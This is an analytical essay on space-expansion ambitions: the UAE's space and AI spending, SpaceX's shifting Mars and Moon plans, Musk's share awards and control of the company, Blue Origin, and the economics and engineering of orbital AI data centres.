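In October 2025 Al Falasi put the country's investment in space at about 44 billion dirhams, or $12 billion (Aletihad's *UAE invests Dh44 bn in space sector as private contribution grows* (2025)). Ata's headline a few months later presented $12 billion as a new commitment, but it is probably the same money. Much of it paid for satellites that carry phone calls and photograph Earth. Even if all of it had gone towards a Martian city of 600,000 people, it would come to only $20,000 per resident.

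The total was roughly half as large in 2015, judging by The National's *UAE investment in thriving space sector nearly doubles to Dh40bn since 2015* (2024), so the country has been adding about $600 million a year. At that rate it would invest another $55 billion or so by 2117. The International Space Station, which normally houses seven people a few hundred kilometres up, cost its partners at least $100 billion. The Emirates' spending is serious for a country of their size, but all their missions so far have been visits. They could afford a city on Mars only if someone else, perhaps Musk, first made the journey enormously cheaper.

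### A landlord and shareholder in AI

The Emirates have put far more money into AI. They appointed the world's first minister for AI in October 2017, eight months after announcing Mars 2117. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both their main AI company, G42, and their AI investment fund, MGX. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. SpaceX has since bought xAI, so MGX may now own a small part of SpaceX.

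In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. G42 is building one gigawatt of it for OpenAI and its partners. In October 2025 a group of investors that included MGX agreed to buy an American data-centre company for about $40 billion, more than three times what the Emirates say they have invested in space.

These deals bring the ruling family income and influence, but not control over the best models. A minority shareholder cannot tell OpenAI what to build, and the campus depends on American chips that need Washington's permission for export. The Emirates also train their own models, including the Falcon series from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, but these are well behind the leading models.

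The same institute played a key part in building the asteroid lander. The space agency is also working with Space42, a satellite and AI company, and New York University's Abu Dhabi campus on a three-dimensional AI model of Mars that uses Hope's data (Technical Review Middle East's *UAE partners launch iMawrth, a planet-wide AI digital twin of Mars*). Both projects would be useful to scientists whether or not anyone moved to Mars.

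Saudi Arabia is similarly wealthy and also wants to depend less on oil, but it does not appear to have declared a goal of settling another world. In 2020 it announced plans to spend about $2 billion on space by 2030, and in 2023 it sent two astronauts to the International Space Station. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, hopes to run about six gigawatts of data centres by 2034. In November 2025 the American government cleared Humain and G42 to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each.

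## Elon Musk, SpaceX and the city on Mars

Elon Musk's planned city of a million people on Mars would reach the fourth expansion level, a self-sustaining settlement. His company SpaceX has carried more than 80% of the mass sent into orbit worldwide each year since 2023, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering. SpaceX has also owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, so Musk controls both businesses through one company.

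Musk was interested in Mars before he founded SpaceX. In 2001 he planned to pay to send a small greenhouse there, hoping that pictures of the plants would revive public interest in space, and he went to Moscow to buy a missile that could launch it. He found the price too high, and in 2002 he founded SpaceX to build cheaper rockets. Its first three launches failed, and by 2008 the company had almost run out of money. Someone who only wanted to get richer had much safer ways to do it, so these years are some of the best evidence that Musk wanted to reach Mars.

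Musk's main argument for the city is that one disaster could wipe out humanity as long as everyone lives on Earth. The city would be a means of survival, so this is not quite a terminal motive, though even a ruler without rivals might want such a refuge. Musk also finds a future among the stars more exciting than any other, which is a terminal motive.

### Ten years of Mars dates

On 27 September 2016, Musk presented his plan for the city at a space congress in Guadalajara, Mexico. Ships carrying a hundred or more people each would leave in fleets, and the city would be self-sustaining 40 to 100 years after the first ship flew. Each ship would be twelve metres wide and made of carbon fibre, according to Quillette (2025). SpaceX later narrowed the design to nine metres, switched to stainless steel and named it Starship.

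The table lists Musk's main Mars dates since then. The first two rows draw on Kelvey's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* and on Quillette. The entry on the twenty-year colony comes from the Davidson Institute, an Israeli science education body, and the plan for five ships comes from a fan-written wiki, Fandom's *Mars Missions*.

| When Musk spoke | Goal or forecast | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
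|---|---|---|
| 2016 | An uncrewed Dragon capsule on Mars by 2018 | SpaceX dropped the mission in 2017 |
| 2016–2017 | Cargo ships in 2022, a crew in 2024 | No ship left |
| December 2020 | People on Mars by 2026 | Nobody has gone |
| April 2024 | An independent colony within about 20 years | Due by about 2044 |
| September 2024 | Uncrewed ships in 2026 (five, in a later post), a crew in 2028 if they land safely | No ship has left |
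| May 2025 | An even chance of uncrewed ships in late 2026 | No ship has left |
| February 2026 | Work on a Mars city starts in five to seven years | Due between 2031 and 2033 |

A ship can reach Mars on a reasonable amount of fuel only when the two planets are in the right positions. Earth circles the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so the same arrangement comes back every 1 ÷ (1/365 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days, or about 26 months. One of these launch windows fell in late 2026. In August 2025 SpaceX still meant to use it for stripped-down test ships that would try to land, according to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship Mars rocket after Flight 10 success?*

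By 5 December 2026 SpaceX had sent nothing to Mars. Starship could not have made the trip, because it had first reached orbit only in September and had never refuelled there. The next launch window for Mars opens around the end of 2028.

SpaceX has been late with many things it plainly wanted, so missed dates alone are poor evidence that Musk doesn't mean what he says. Its Falcon Heavy rocket flew in 2018, five years after the first target, and now carries satellites for paying customers. China's lunar planners are late too, usually by one to three years. The first Mars landing is different because it has not come any closer. In 2016 the target date was two years away, and Musk's latest timetable puts work on the city at least five years away.

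The date for the finished city, however, has moved earlier. In 2016 Musk expected the city to take at least 40 years from the first flight to Mars, and in 2024 he gave it about 20 years, although no ship had flown there in between. Like the date in the Emirates' plan for 2117, this one is so far off that he can change it without anyone being able to check it.

### Why the Moon now comes first

On 2 January 2025 Musk wrote on X that SpaceX was going straight to Mars and that the Moon was "a distraction". On 8 February 2026 he wrote that the company had already shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He thought SpaceX could build it in less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than twenty. He said SpaceX would still start building the Mars city in five to seven years, and that its mission was still to extend life and consciousness to the stars.

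Musk's reasons were practical. Ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months and take about six months to arrive, but SpaceX could launch to the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days. Over ten years, it would have about 365 chances to reach the Moon and four or five to reach Mars. If a valve fails on the Moon, engineers can send a better one the same month, while residents of Mars might wait more than two years for one.

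This is a good argument for the Moon, but it was just as good in January 2025, because the planets' orbits had not changed since then. Something else must explain why Musk changed his mind thirteen months later.

One candidate is NASA, which has awarded SpaceX about $4 billion to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of Starship. CBS News' *SpaceX's giant Super Heavy-Starship rocket blasts off on key test flight* (2026) describes the rocket as essential to the Artemis landings. In October 2025 NASA's acting head complained that SpaceX was behind schedule and invited competitors to bid, which gave the company reason to show more interest in the Moon. But the whole award, spread over many years, is only about a fifth of what SpaceX earned in 2025. NASA also wants landings and a base, and had not asked for a city.

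The AI business explains the timing better. SpaceX applied to launch its million computing satellites on 30 January 2026, took over xAI on 2 February and had publicly made the Moon a higher priority than Mars by 8 February. It later told investors that a lunar presence would "enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth". The Moon could supply materials for AI satellites, but Mars is much too far away.

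SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would rather hear about something that could happen within ten years. That may have affected how Musk presented the change. It can't be the whole explanation, because the company was open with investors about its interest in Mars and included an artist's picture of life there in its prospectus.

Starship's delays probably also contributed to the shift to the Moon. By February 2026 the rocket had not reached orbit, and a flight to Mars that year was already very unlikely. The new priority meant Musk could miss the 2026 Mars window without having to explain a failure.

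Musk's claim that the mission had not changed is true if the mission is simply to spread life beyond Earth, but less convincing if the aim is a refuge that can survive without Earth. The Moon has very little carbon or nitrogen, which people and plants need, while the Martian atmosphere contains both. A lunar city might grow faster at first but depend on imports for longer. Musk may still want a city on Mars, but he has evidently put the Moon first.

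The change did Musk very little harm. He had told millions of followers in a post that the Moon was a distraction, and he reversed that position in another post. Four months later SpaceX offered the public about $75 billion of shares in the largest stock-market listing ever.

### What Starship can do so far

Every version of the plan, for the Moon or Mars, depends on Starship, which consists of a booster called Super Heavy and a ship on top that goes to orbit. SpaceX wants to reuse both within hours, which it hopes will cut the price of reaching orbit by at least 99% from the historical average.

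The rocket first flew in April 2023. In early 2025 SpaceX lost three ships in a row during test flights, and that June a fourth exploded on a test stand. A redesigned third version made its first flight in May 2026 and its second in July.

Starship reached orbit on 28 September 2026, ten years and a day after Musk's talk in Guadalajara. It released 26 Starlink internet satellites, but one engine had shut down too early and the flight ended ahead of schedule, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026).

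The next flight, on 13 November, went better. The ship released another 26 satellites and stayed up for 22.5 hours. Then the launch tower caught it with two giant mechanical arms, the first such catch of a ship returning from orbit (Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026)). SpaceX had caught the booster on three earlier flights and hoped to do so again, but sent it into the Gulf of Mexico for safety reasons (Boyle's *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (2026)).

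The ability to launch satellites and bring the ship home is already valuable because it lets SpaceX expand Starlink. A trip to Mars needs several more abilities, most urgently refuelling in orbit. Starship burns nearly all its fuel to reach orbit, and its tanks hold roughly 1,500 tonnes. The current version should be able to lift 100 tonnes, so filling one ship would take about fifteen tanker flights. Ground crews would have to dock two ships and then pump extremely cold liquids between them in weightlessness. SpaceX has not yet had two Starships in orbit at the same time.

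The ship would also have to work for six months in deep space and land on a planet with very thin air. To come home, it would need fuel sent ahead from Earth or made on Mars from ice and carbon dioxide. Nobody has demonstrated the machinery for making that fuel, as *Scientific American* pointed out before the 2026 launch window. To carry a crew, SpaceX must add life support and prove that the ship is safe enough. *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026), a *Space.com* review of the rocket's first decade, also stresses that Starship has yet to demonstrate many major capabilities.

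In August 2026 SpaceX forecast that Starship would fly at least once a day within about a year (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*). Starship flew twice in the next four months. Even one flight a day would be far too few for Musk's city of a million people. Carrying them in ships of a hundred would take 10,000 passenger flights. If each ship needed fuel from ten tankers, the total would be 110,000 launches, which would take about 300 years at one a day. Children born on Mars would reduce the number of passengers, but cargo would add many more flights.

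### AI, satellites and lunar factories

xAI makes the Grok family of AI models and had itself bought X in March 2025. Musk controlled SpaceX and xAI before the merger, so he was on both sides of the deal. It changed SpaceX's finances completely. In 2025 the rocket and internet businesses together made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. The AI business lost $6.4 billion, so the combined company had a loss of $2.6 billion.

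SpaceX justified the merger mainly by pointing to the shortage of electricity for data centres on Earth. In orbit, solar panels can generate power almost without interruption. SpaceX expects to begin launching AI satellites as early as 2028 and eventually wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, that would require launching a million tonnes a year, 135 times the total SpaceX had put into orbit by March 2026. Engineers and investors disagree about whether orbital computing could ever be cheaper than data centres on the ground.

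Lunar factories are supposed to allow even faster growth. They would make satellites partly from lunar material, and an electromagnetic track could launch them into space without rockets. Escaping the Moon takes about one-twentieth as much energy per kilogram as escaping Earth, and there is no air to slow the satellites down. But the factories would also have to make or import chips, solar cells and thousands of other parts, and nobody has yet manufactured anything on the Moon.

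The chips might come from Terafab, a project with Tesla and Intel whose long-term goal is to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power. According to the prospectus, the partners had agreed only on a general framework, with no timetable or budget for any specific project. The lunar factories and Terafab are therefore stated ambitions. If they worked, they would be industry in space, the third expansion level, and would have paying customers, unlike a Mars city.

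SpaceX reports its results in three parts, shown in the table. The 2025 figures come from the prospectus and treat xAI as if it had belonged to SpaceX all year. The latest figures come from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

| Business | Revenue, 2025 | Operating result, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Revenue, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space (rockets and spacecraft) | $4.1 billion | –$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
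| Connectivity (mostly Starlink) | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $5.3 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | –$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.6 billion |

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. It made an operating loss of $143 million in the second quarter and a profit of $2.8 billion in the third, when the AI business brought in over half of all revenue. Much of that business is leasing computers to other AI companies, including Anthropic and Google. The AI business operates entirely on the ground, so none of the new income depends on orbital computing.

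None of the three businesses is devoted to Mars. SpaceX's most relevant spending is the $3 billion it put into developing Starship in 2025, less than a quarter of what it invested in AI infrastructure. Even that is weak evidence of a commitment to Mars, because Starlink and the AI satellites need the same rocket. Some of Starship's design does suggest Mars is a goal. For example, it burns methane, which settlers could make there. But methane also suits reusable engines, and Blue Origin and several Chinese companies have chosen it for rockets that aren't designed to take people to Mars.

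The prospectus summary lists two growth strategies for the space business: increasing the payload that SpaceX's rockets can carry, and establishing a lunar economy with transport, manufacturing and energy production. Mars appears in the company's mission but not on this list.

### A billion shares for a million Martians

However, SpaceX's board has tied a large reward to Mars. In January 2026 it gave Musk one billion restricted shares, which he cannot sell until they *vest*, or become fully his. The shares are split into fifteen equal parts, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026).

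Each part vests only if SpaceX meets two conditions. The first is a target for the company's total market value, which rises with each part and ends at $7.5 trillion. Fortune (2026) put the expected value at the listing at $1.75 trillion, less than a quarter of the final target. The second condition, which is the same for all fifteen parts, is a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants. No shares vest without a colony of that size, however much SpaceX is worth.

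Ervine (2026) points out in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* that there is no deadline for establishing the colony. Musk must still be working for SpaceX when its board certifies that the colony exists. Musk's votes elect the board's members, though it would be hard for them to misstate the population of a city of a million people by much.

A second award, of 300 million shares, replaced one that Musk had held at xAI. It depends on market value and on data centres in space with a capacity of 100 terawatts, about five times the power humanity now uses for everything. If SpaceX added 100 gigawatts a year, it would reach that capacity in a thousand years. Using lunar factories to add a terawatt or more a year could reduce that to a century or less.

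The two awards were worth about $175 billion on paper at the listing price of $135 a share, and could eventually be worth up to $1.1 trillion. These estimates are from *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX* (Gerut, 2026).

The Mars award gives Musk a weaker financial incentive than its size suggests. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that the colony will exist while he is still in charge. The award could be worth about $600 billion, so its expected value to him would be $6 billion, or less if he minds waiting decades. He already has around five billion other shares. If heavy spending on Mars lowered the share price by 1%, those shares would immediately lose nearly $7 billion. An investor in Musk's position who cared only about money would spend nothing on Mars unless it also helped the rest of the company.

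The award isn't a costly commitment either, because if Musk gave up he would lose a chance of receiving the shares but would not have to pay anything. It clearly did not keep Mars first, since the board granted it in January and Musk moved the Moon ahead of Mars the next month. An award with nearer targets and deadlines, such as a greenhouse on Mars by 2035, would have been a better test of his intentions.

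The other view is that the awards are mainly about control. Each of the 1.3 billion shares carries ten votes, and Musk can use those votes now, even if the shares never vest. Gerut quotes Eric Hoffmann, a pay consultant, who gives Musk "a 0.00% chance" of meeting the Mars and data-centre goals and thinks Musk wants complete control of the company. Hoffmann also sees the goals as marketing for the share sale.

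But Musk would control SpaceX even without these votes. After the listing he was due to have about 82.4% of all votes. Judging by the number of shares he holds, he would have had roughly 78% if the board had never made the awards. The awards mainly help him keep control for longer. Shares that he sells drop to one vote each, so he would eventually lose his majority if he sold too many. With the award shares, he could sell about $160 billion more of his other stock before that happened.

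The awards therefore do more to protect Musk's position than to commit him to Mars. He may still sincerely want to go there, since a founder who feared other shareholders would cancel the city would also want to keep control for as long as possible.

### What SpaceX tells investors

In its mission statement, SpaceX promises to make life multiplanetary and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". The prospectus then has almost forty pages of risk factors. According to Ervine, these describe challenges the company faces in achieving this mission, many as ordinary as getting launch licences from the Federal Aviation Administration.

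SpaceX also describes the Mars and data-centre milestones as "improbable". Under American accounting rules, a company has to record the cost of such an award once it judges that the conditions will probably be met. By calling them improbable, SpaceX avoids recording an expense of many billions of dollars. It would have to use much the same language if it gave the city a 30% chance, so the word may not mean, as Gerut thinks it does, that even the company doesn't believe Musk can reach the milestones.

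Neither the mission statement nor the warnings reliably show what SpaceX's managers believe. The mission statement helps sell shares and recruit engineers. The warnings protect the company from investors who might sue it for hiding a danger, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. More importantly, the prospectus does not oblige SpaceX to spend any particular sum on Mars. Someone who bought shares because of the city would have no claim against the company merely because it decided to build AI satellites instead.

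### Who could stop or redirect the plan

Musk has the final say inside SpaceX. He holds a majority of the Class B shares, whose holders elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists. Only they can remove him as chief executive or chairman. *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) describes these terms. In that letter, the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, asked SpaceX to weaken his control. The council wanted one vote per share or, failing that, an end date for the extra votes. It suggested seven years, while SpaceX had set no end date.

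Shareholders can't easily go to court either. To sue Musk or the directors on the company's behalf, a shareholder must own at least 3% of it, which would have cost more than $50 billion at the listing. Putting a proposal to a vote also requires a 3% stake, and the shareholder must seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk has more than 80%, so the shareholder has to approach him. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, soon after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay award at Tesla.

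Within the company, Musk has the kind of unchecked power that defines a narrow regime, but people outside it can still obstruct him. SpaceX needs government licences to launch rockets and run satellites, and the American government is one of its largest customers. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Donald Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, NASA's only regular way of sending astronauts into orbit from American soil, but he withdrew the threat within hours. Trump did not carry out his threat either, though each could have hurt the other badly.

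Lenders may gain some influence too. Analysts expect SpaceX's debt to rise from about $51 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut, mostly because of its investment plans. Banks and bondholders want interest payments, which SpaceX can fund with revenue from AI customers. A Mars city would be the easiest project to postpone if money ran short, because it has no revenue to help make those payments.

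These outsiders can delay or prevent a settlement, but none can make Musk build one. If he lost interest, his engineers might be disappointed and some would leave, but the company would still have its internet and AI customers, and its share price would probably be higher.

### After Musk

Musk, who was born in 1971, estimated in February 2026 that a city on Mars would take more than twenty years. On that schedule, he will be at least 74 when it is finished, and probably much older. The plan will almost certainly need a successor who wants it as much as he does.

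After Musk's death, much would depend on what happened to his votes. Class B shares lose their extra votes when they change hands, according to the Council of Institutional Investors, though company charters often make exceptions for family trusts and heirs. If the heirs kept the extra votes, they could continue the plan or drop it as freely as Musk can now. If the shares fell to one vote each, the estate would still have the largest block, but other investors together could outvote it. Musk owned about 42% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026).

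Musk might also leave but keep his shares. He would lose any chance of the Mars award, but he could still choose the directors and, through them, the next chief executive. Gwynne Shotwell, who became SpaceX's president in 2008, has long run its daily business, so launches would continue. Starlink and the AI business could do well under a manager with no interest in Mars.

In the 1960s Walt Disney planned EPCOT, a working city in Florida for 20,000 people. He died in December 1966, and his company decided it did not want to run a city. It kept the name and opened EPCOT as a theme park in 1982.

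## Jeff Bezos, Google and OpenAI on moving industry and computing into orbit

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, wanted people to live in space long before Musk started SpaceX. He wants them to live mostly in enormous rotating stations rather than on other planets. He also wants to move heavy industry off Earth, and he expects data centres to be among the first facilities moved. Google and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have been interested mainly in the data centres, which would need sunlight but would not require people to live in space.

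### A trillion people in rotating stations

In 1982 Bezos, then eighteen, told the Miami Herald that he wanted to build hotels, amusement parks and colonies in orbit for two or three million people, so that Earth could become a park. He then studied at Princeton, where the physicist Gerard O'Neill had designed such colonies. O'Neill described them in *The High Frontier* (1976) and thought the first could be ready by about 1990.

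The largest of O'Neill's designs is an air-filled cylinder 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres across. People live on the inside of its curved wall. As the cylinder spins, the wall pushes them towards the centre, which feels like weight. To match Earth's gravity, one turn must take 2π√(*r*/*g*), where *r* is the cylinder's radius and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity on Earth. With a radius of 3,200 metres, one turn takes 114 seconds. A smaller station would have to spin faster to produce the same weight, and many people feel sick above about two turns a minute. Staying below that limit requires a radius of at least 225 metres.

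Three strips of land run the length of the cylinder, with three long windows between them. Mirrors outside reflect sunlight through the windows, and tilting the mirrors makes day and night. O'Neill proposed joining the cylinders in pairs that spin in opposite directions. Their spins cancel out, so the pair can easily turn to follow the Sun.

Most of the material would come from the Moon, because lifting it from there takes much less energy than lifting it from Earth. In 1975 a NASA summer study designed a ring-shaped station for only 10,000 people and found that it would need about ten million tonnes of material, nearly all of it lunar soil to block radiation. SpaceX, by comparison, had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit in total by March 2026.

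In a talk in Washington in May 2019, Bezos explained why he prefers space stations to planets as places for people to live. Mars has about as much surface as Earth has land, so settling it would at best double the room. Its gravity is only 38% of Earth's, and a trip there and back takes years. A station can have full gravity and good weather, and if it stays near Earth, its inhabitants can return to visit. Builders can also keep adding stations as long as they have material.

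Bezos's argument for leaving Earth is about energy. If energy use grows by 3% a year, he said, people will have to cover the whole planet with solar panels within about two centuries. The arithmetic is roughly right. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and panels over all of Earth's surface might supply 17,000. At 3% growth a year, energy use would reach that level in about 230 years. But it has recently grown by closer to 1.5% a year, and at that rate it would take about 450 years.

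Bezos thinks the alternative to expanding into space is rationing, and that a civilisation that stopped growing would be bleak. With the resources of the Solar System, he said, a trillion people could be alive at once, including a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins. He assumed a million people per station, so a trillion people would need a million stations. Earth would keep its homes and light industry.

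Bezos's goal of a trillion people living in space stations goes far beyond one city on Mars, though both are at the fourth expansion level. Protecting Earth is an instrumental motive, but the wish for a trillion people looks more like a terminal one, since the eight billion alive today don't need a trillion others for anything. Bezos gave no date for this goal and said that later generations would build the stations. He sees his own job as making space cheap to reach.

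Bezos was more specific in October 2025, at a technology conference in Turin. He expected millions of people to live in space within a couple of decades, mostly because they wanted to, since robots would do the work there more cheaply. About ten people live in orbit now, and that number would have to double every fourteen months to reach even one million by 2045. He also predicted gigawatt data centres in orbit within ten to twenty years, and said they would eventually cost less than those on the ground. That forecast is easier to believe, partly because it doesn't depend on people wanting to move to space.

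### What Blue Origin has built

Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000 and was its only investor for 26 years. On 7 December 2026 the company announced that it had raised more than $10 billion from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, at a valuation of over $140 billion (Revell, *Inside the $10B funding round for Jeff Bezos’ Blue Origin*, 2026). Bezos supplied $2 billion of it, bringing his total investment to about $30 billion (HedgeCo Insights, *Blue Origin Raises More Than $10 Billion in First Outside Round*, 2026). By comparison, the United Arab Emirates says it has invested $12 billion in space.

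Blue Origin had few customers for most of that time, so the $30 billion is strong evidence that Bezos wanted more than a quick profit. It is weaker evidence that he wanted to build habitats, because a big rocket has many other uses. At that valuation, the new investors' $8 billion or so would have bought only about 6% of the company, so Bezos almost certainly still controls it.

Blue Origin's main rocket, New Glenn, first reached orbit in January 2025. Its second flight, that November, launched two small NASA probes to Mars, and the booster landed. The third flight, in April 2026, left a satellite in the wrong orbit. On 28 May, another New Glenn exploded during an engine test and damaged the rocket's only working launch pad, according to Tech Times' *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026). The company hoped to fly again by the end of the year, but EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets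 January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) put the next launch in January 2027.

Amazon ordered 120 more New Glenn launches for its satellite internet network on 3 December (Wall, *Rocket megadeal*, 2026). It had already booked 24. Seventy of the new flights would use a larger version of the rocket that has never flown, according to GeekRadar's *Blue Origin raises over $10 billion* (2026). The regulator allows up to 12 New Glenn launches a year and is considering raising the limit to 50. At 12 a year, Amazon's 144 flights would take 12 years. Amazon is an unusual customer because Bezos is its executive chairman, but it would need to launch its satellites no matter who owned the rockets.

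The company's work on the Moon is closer to Bezos's vision. Its Blue Moon cargo lander should carry about three tonnes to the surface. It was supposed to fly in 2026, but it needs the New Glenn rocket and has not yet launched. In 2023 NASA awarded Blue Origin $3.4 billion for a larger version to land astronauts, and the company said it would contribute more than that itself. In January 2026 it paused its tourist flights for at least two years to concentrate on the Moon. Its small New Shepard rocket had taken nearly a hundred passengers, including Bezos, to the edge of space for a few minutes. Pausing these flights suggests that the Moon matters more to Bezos than tourism does, although NASA is also a much bigger customer than the tourists were.

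Blue Origin has also made solar cells from imitation lunar soil, and NASA gave it about $35 million in 2023 to develop the process. If the process worked on the Moon, settlers or robots could produce power there without bringing panels from Earth. The grant is small, but the project is one of the few anywhere that O'Neill's stations would need and that have little other use. The company does not appear to be building even a small rotating habitat.

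Blue Origin has announced two large groups of satellites. TeraWave would carry data between data centres, companies and governments. Project Sunrise would be an orbital data centre, and Blue Origin has asked the FCC for permission to operate 51,600 satellites for it, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* If each satellite had the same mass and power as one of SpaceX's recent Starlinks, Project Sunrise would supply about 1.4 gigawatts and weigh about 30,000 tonnes. Launching it would take over 400 flights of the larger version of Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket.

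Bezos could still drop the habitats and lose almost nothing, as nobody has paid for one. The landers and launches would be harder to abandon because of the contracts with NASA and Amazon. He has less power over AI than Musk has. He owns less than a tenth of Amazon, which builds its own models and has invested billions in Anthropic. In November 2025 he also became co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, a start-up that applies AI to engineering and manufacturing.

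### How an orbital data centre would work

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that satellites already use AI for small jobs, such as spotting clouds in pictures and planning their own tasks. Moving whole data centres into orbit is attractive because electricity has become hard to get on the ground. New American power projects have recently waited about five years to connect to the grid, and some AI companies have installed their own gas turbines to avoid the queue.

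Google's Project Suncatcher has the most detailed public design for computing in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes groups of small satellites about 650 kilometres up, each carrying solar panels and Google's own AI chips. Only queries and results would travel between the satellites and the ground, so the design avoids the long-standing problem of beaming power down to Earth.

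The satellites would follow the line between day and night, passing close to both poles. Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the orbit, just enough to keep it facing the Sun all year. A panel there would collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at a middle latitude, because it would have nearly constant sunlight and no clouds. Forethought gives a ratio of three to five because it compares orbit with a sunny site.

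The chips turn all of that electricity into heat. On the ground, air or water carries the heat away, but a satellite can only radiate it into space. A surface radiates at most σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and *T* is its temperature in kelvins. At 40°C that is about 545 watts per square metre from each side of a radiator panel, over three times as much as at −40°C. A gigawatt data centre would therefore need a little over one square kilometre of radiators, less than half the area of its solar panels.

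Many sceptics consider heat the fatal flaw of orbital data centres. The radiators on the International Space Station shed only about 13 watts per kilogram. A recent Starlink satellite weighs 575 kilograms and, by Google's estimate, generates about 28 kilowatts. Radiators like the station's would need to weigh more than two tonnes to shed that much heat. Forethought replies that the station's radiators are heavy and run at about −40°C. Carbon-fibre panels at 40°C could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, so 80 to 165 kilograms of them would be enough. Engineers have demonstrated each of these improvements separately, but nobody has combined them at the scale a data centre would need. Heat seems to be a problem that good design can reduce, and no law of physics prevents this.

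Radiation slowly wears chips out, and a single particle can flip a bit and cause an unnoticed error in a calculation. Behind shielding, a chip in this orbit should absorb about 750 rads (a unit of radiation dose) over five years. When Google tested its chips in a proton beam, their memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, and the other parts were still working at 15,000.

The flipped bits could be more troublesome. Google's test chips made about one hidden error for every 17 rads of radiation, or roughly nine a year at the expected dose. For a chip answering one question a second, that is about one error in three million answers, which most users would never notice. Training is different because thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks, and a run on 10,000 chips would have one such error about every six minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that this needs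 further study.

Training also requires the chips to exchange enormous amounts of data. Today's satellite laser links carry up to about 100 gigabits a second, and Google wants around 10,000. It proposes flying the satellites very close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so at half the distance a receiver catches four times as much light. In the example design, 81 satellites fly within a kilometre of the group's centre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. The team sent 800 gigabits a second each way through a short stretch of air in a laboratory test. Forethought expects orbital data centres to run finished models at first, with training remaining on the ground.

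### What launch would have to cost

Google compares the cost of launching a satellite with the cost of electricity on Earth. A Starlink satellite that supplies 28 kilowatts for five years provides 140 kilowatt-years. At $200 a kilogram, launching the 575-kilogram satellite would cost $115,000, or a little over $800 per kilowatt-year. American data centres pay between 6 and 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, and cooling and other overheads add 9% to 40%, so the electricity for a kilowatt of computing costs between $570 and $3,000 a year.

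At $200 a kilogram, launch would cost about as much as ground power. At $3,600, roughly today's price on SpaceX's Falcon 9, it would cost five times as much as the most expensive ground power. The satellite's weight matters as much as the launch price. The table gives estimates by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues for four existing designs.

| Satellite | Mass | Power | Lifespan | Launch cost per kilowatt-year at $3,600/kg | Launch cost per kilowatt-year at $200/kg |
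|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 575 kg | 28 kW | 5 years | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 260 kg | 7 kW | 5 years | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| OneWeb | 150 kg | 0.8 kW | 5 years | $135,800 | $7,500 |
| Iridium | 860 kg | 2 kW | 12.5 years | $124,600 | $6,900 |

The comparison leaves out the cost of chips, which both kinds of data centre need, and the cost of building the satellites. On the ground, the building and its electrical equipment cost very roughly $10 million per megawatt, or about $670 a year for each kilowatt when spread over fifteen years. Adding electricity brings the cost of a ground data centre to between $1,240 and $3,700 per kilowatt-year before chips. With launch at $200 a kilogram, a 28-kilowatt satellite would have to cost about $60,000 to build to match the lower figure, or about $400,000 to match the higher one. SpaceX does not publish the cost of a Starlink,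 but $60,000 seems very low for a satellite.

The cost of building the satellites gets less attention than the rockets. A commenter on *Will we really put data centers in space*, the forum version of Forethought's article, objects that the article's cost estimate must cover propulsion, navigation, laser links, batteries and testing as well as metal frames, which makes a satellite far more complicated than a modular building. Mass production might lower the price, as it has for solar panels, but the satellites' makers have not yet shown by how much.

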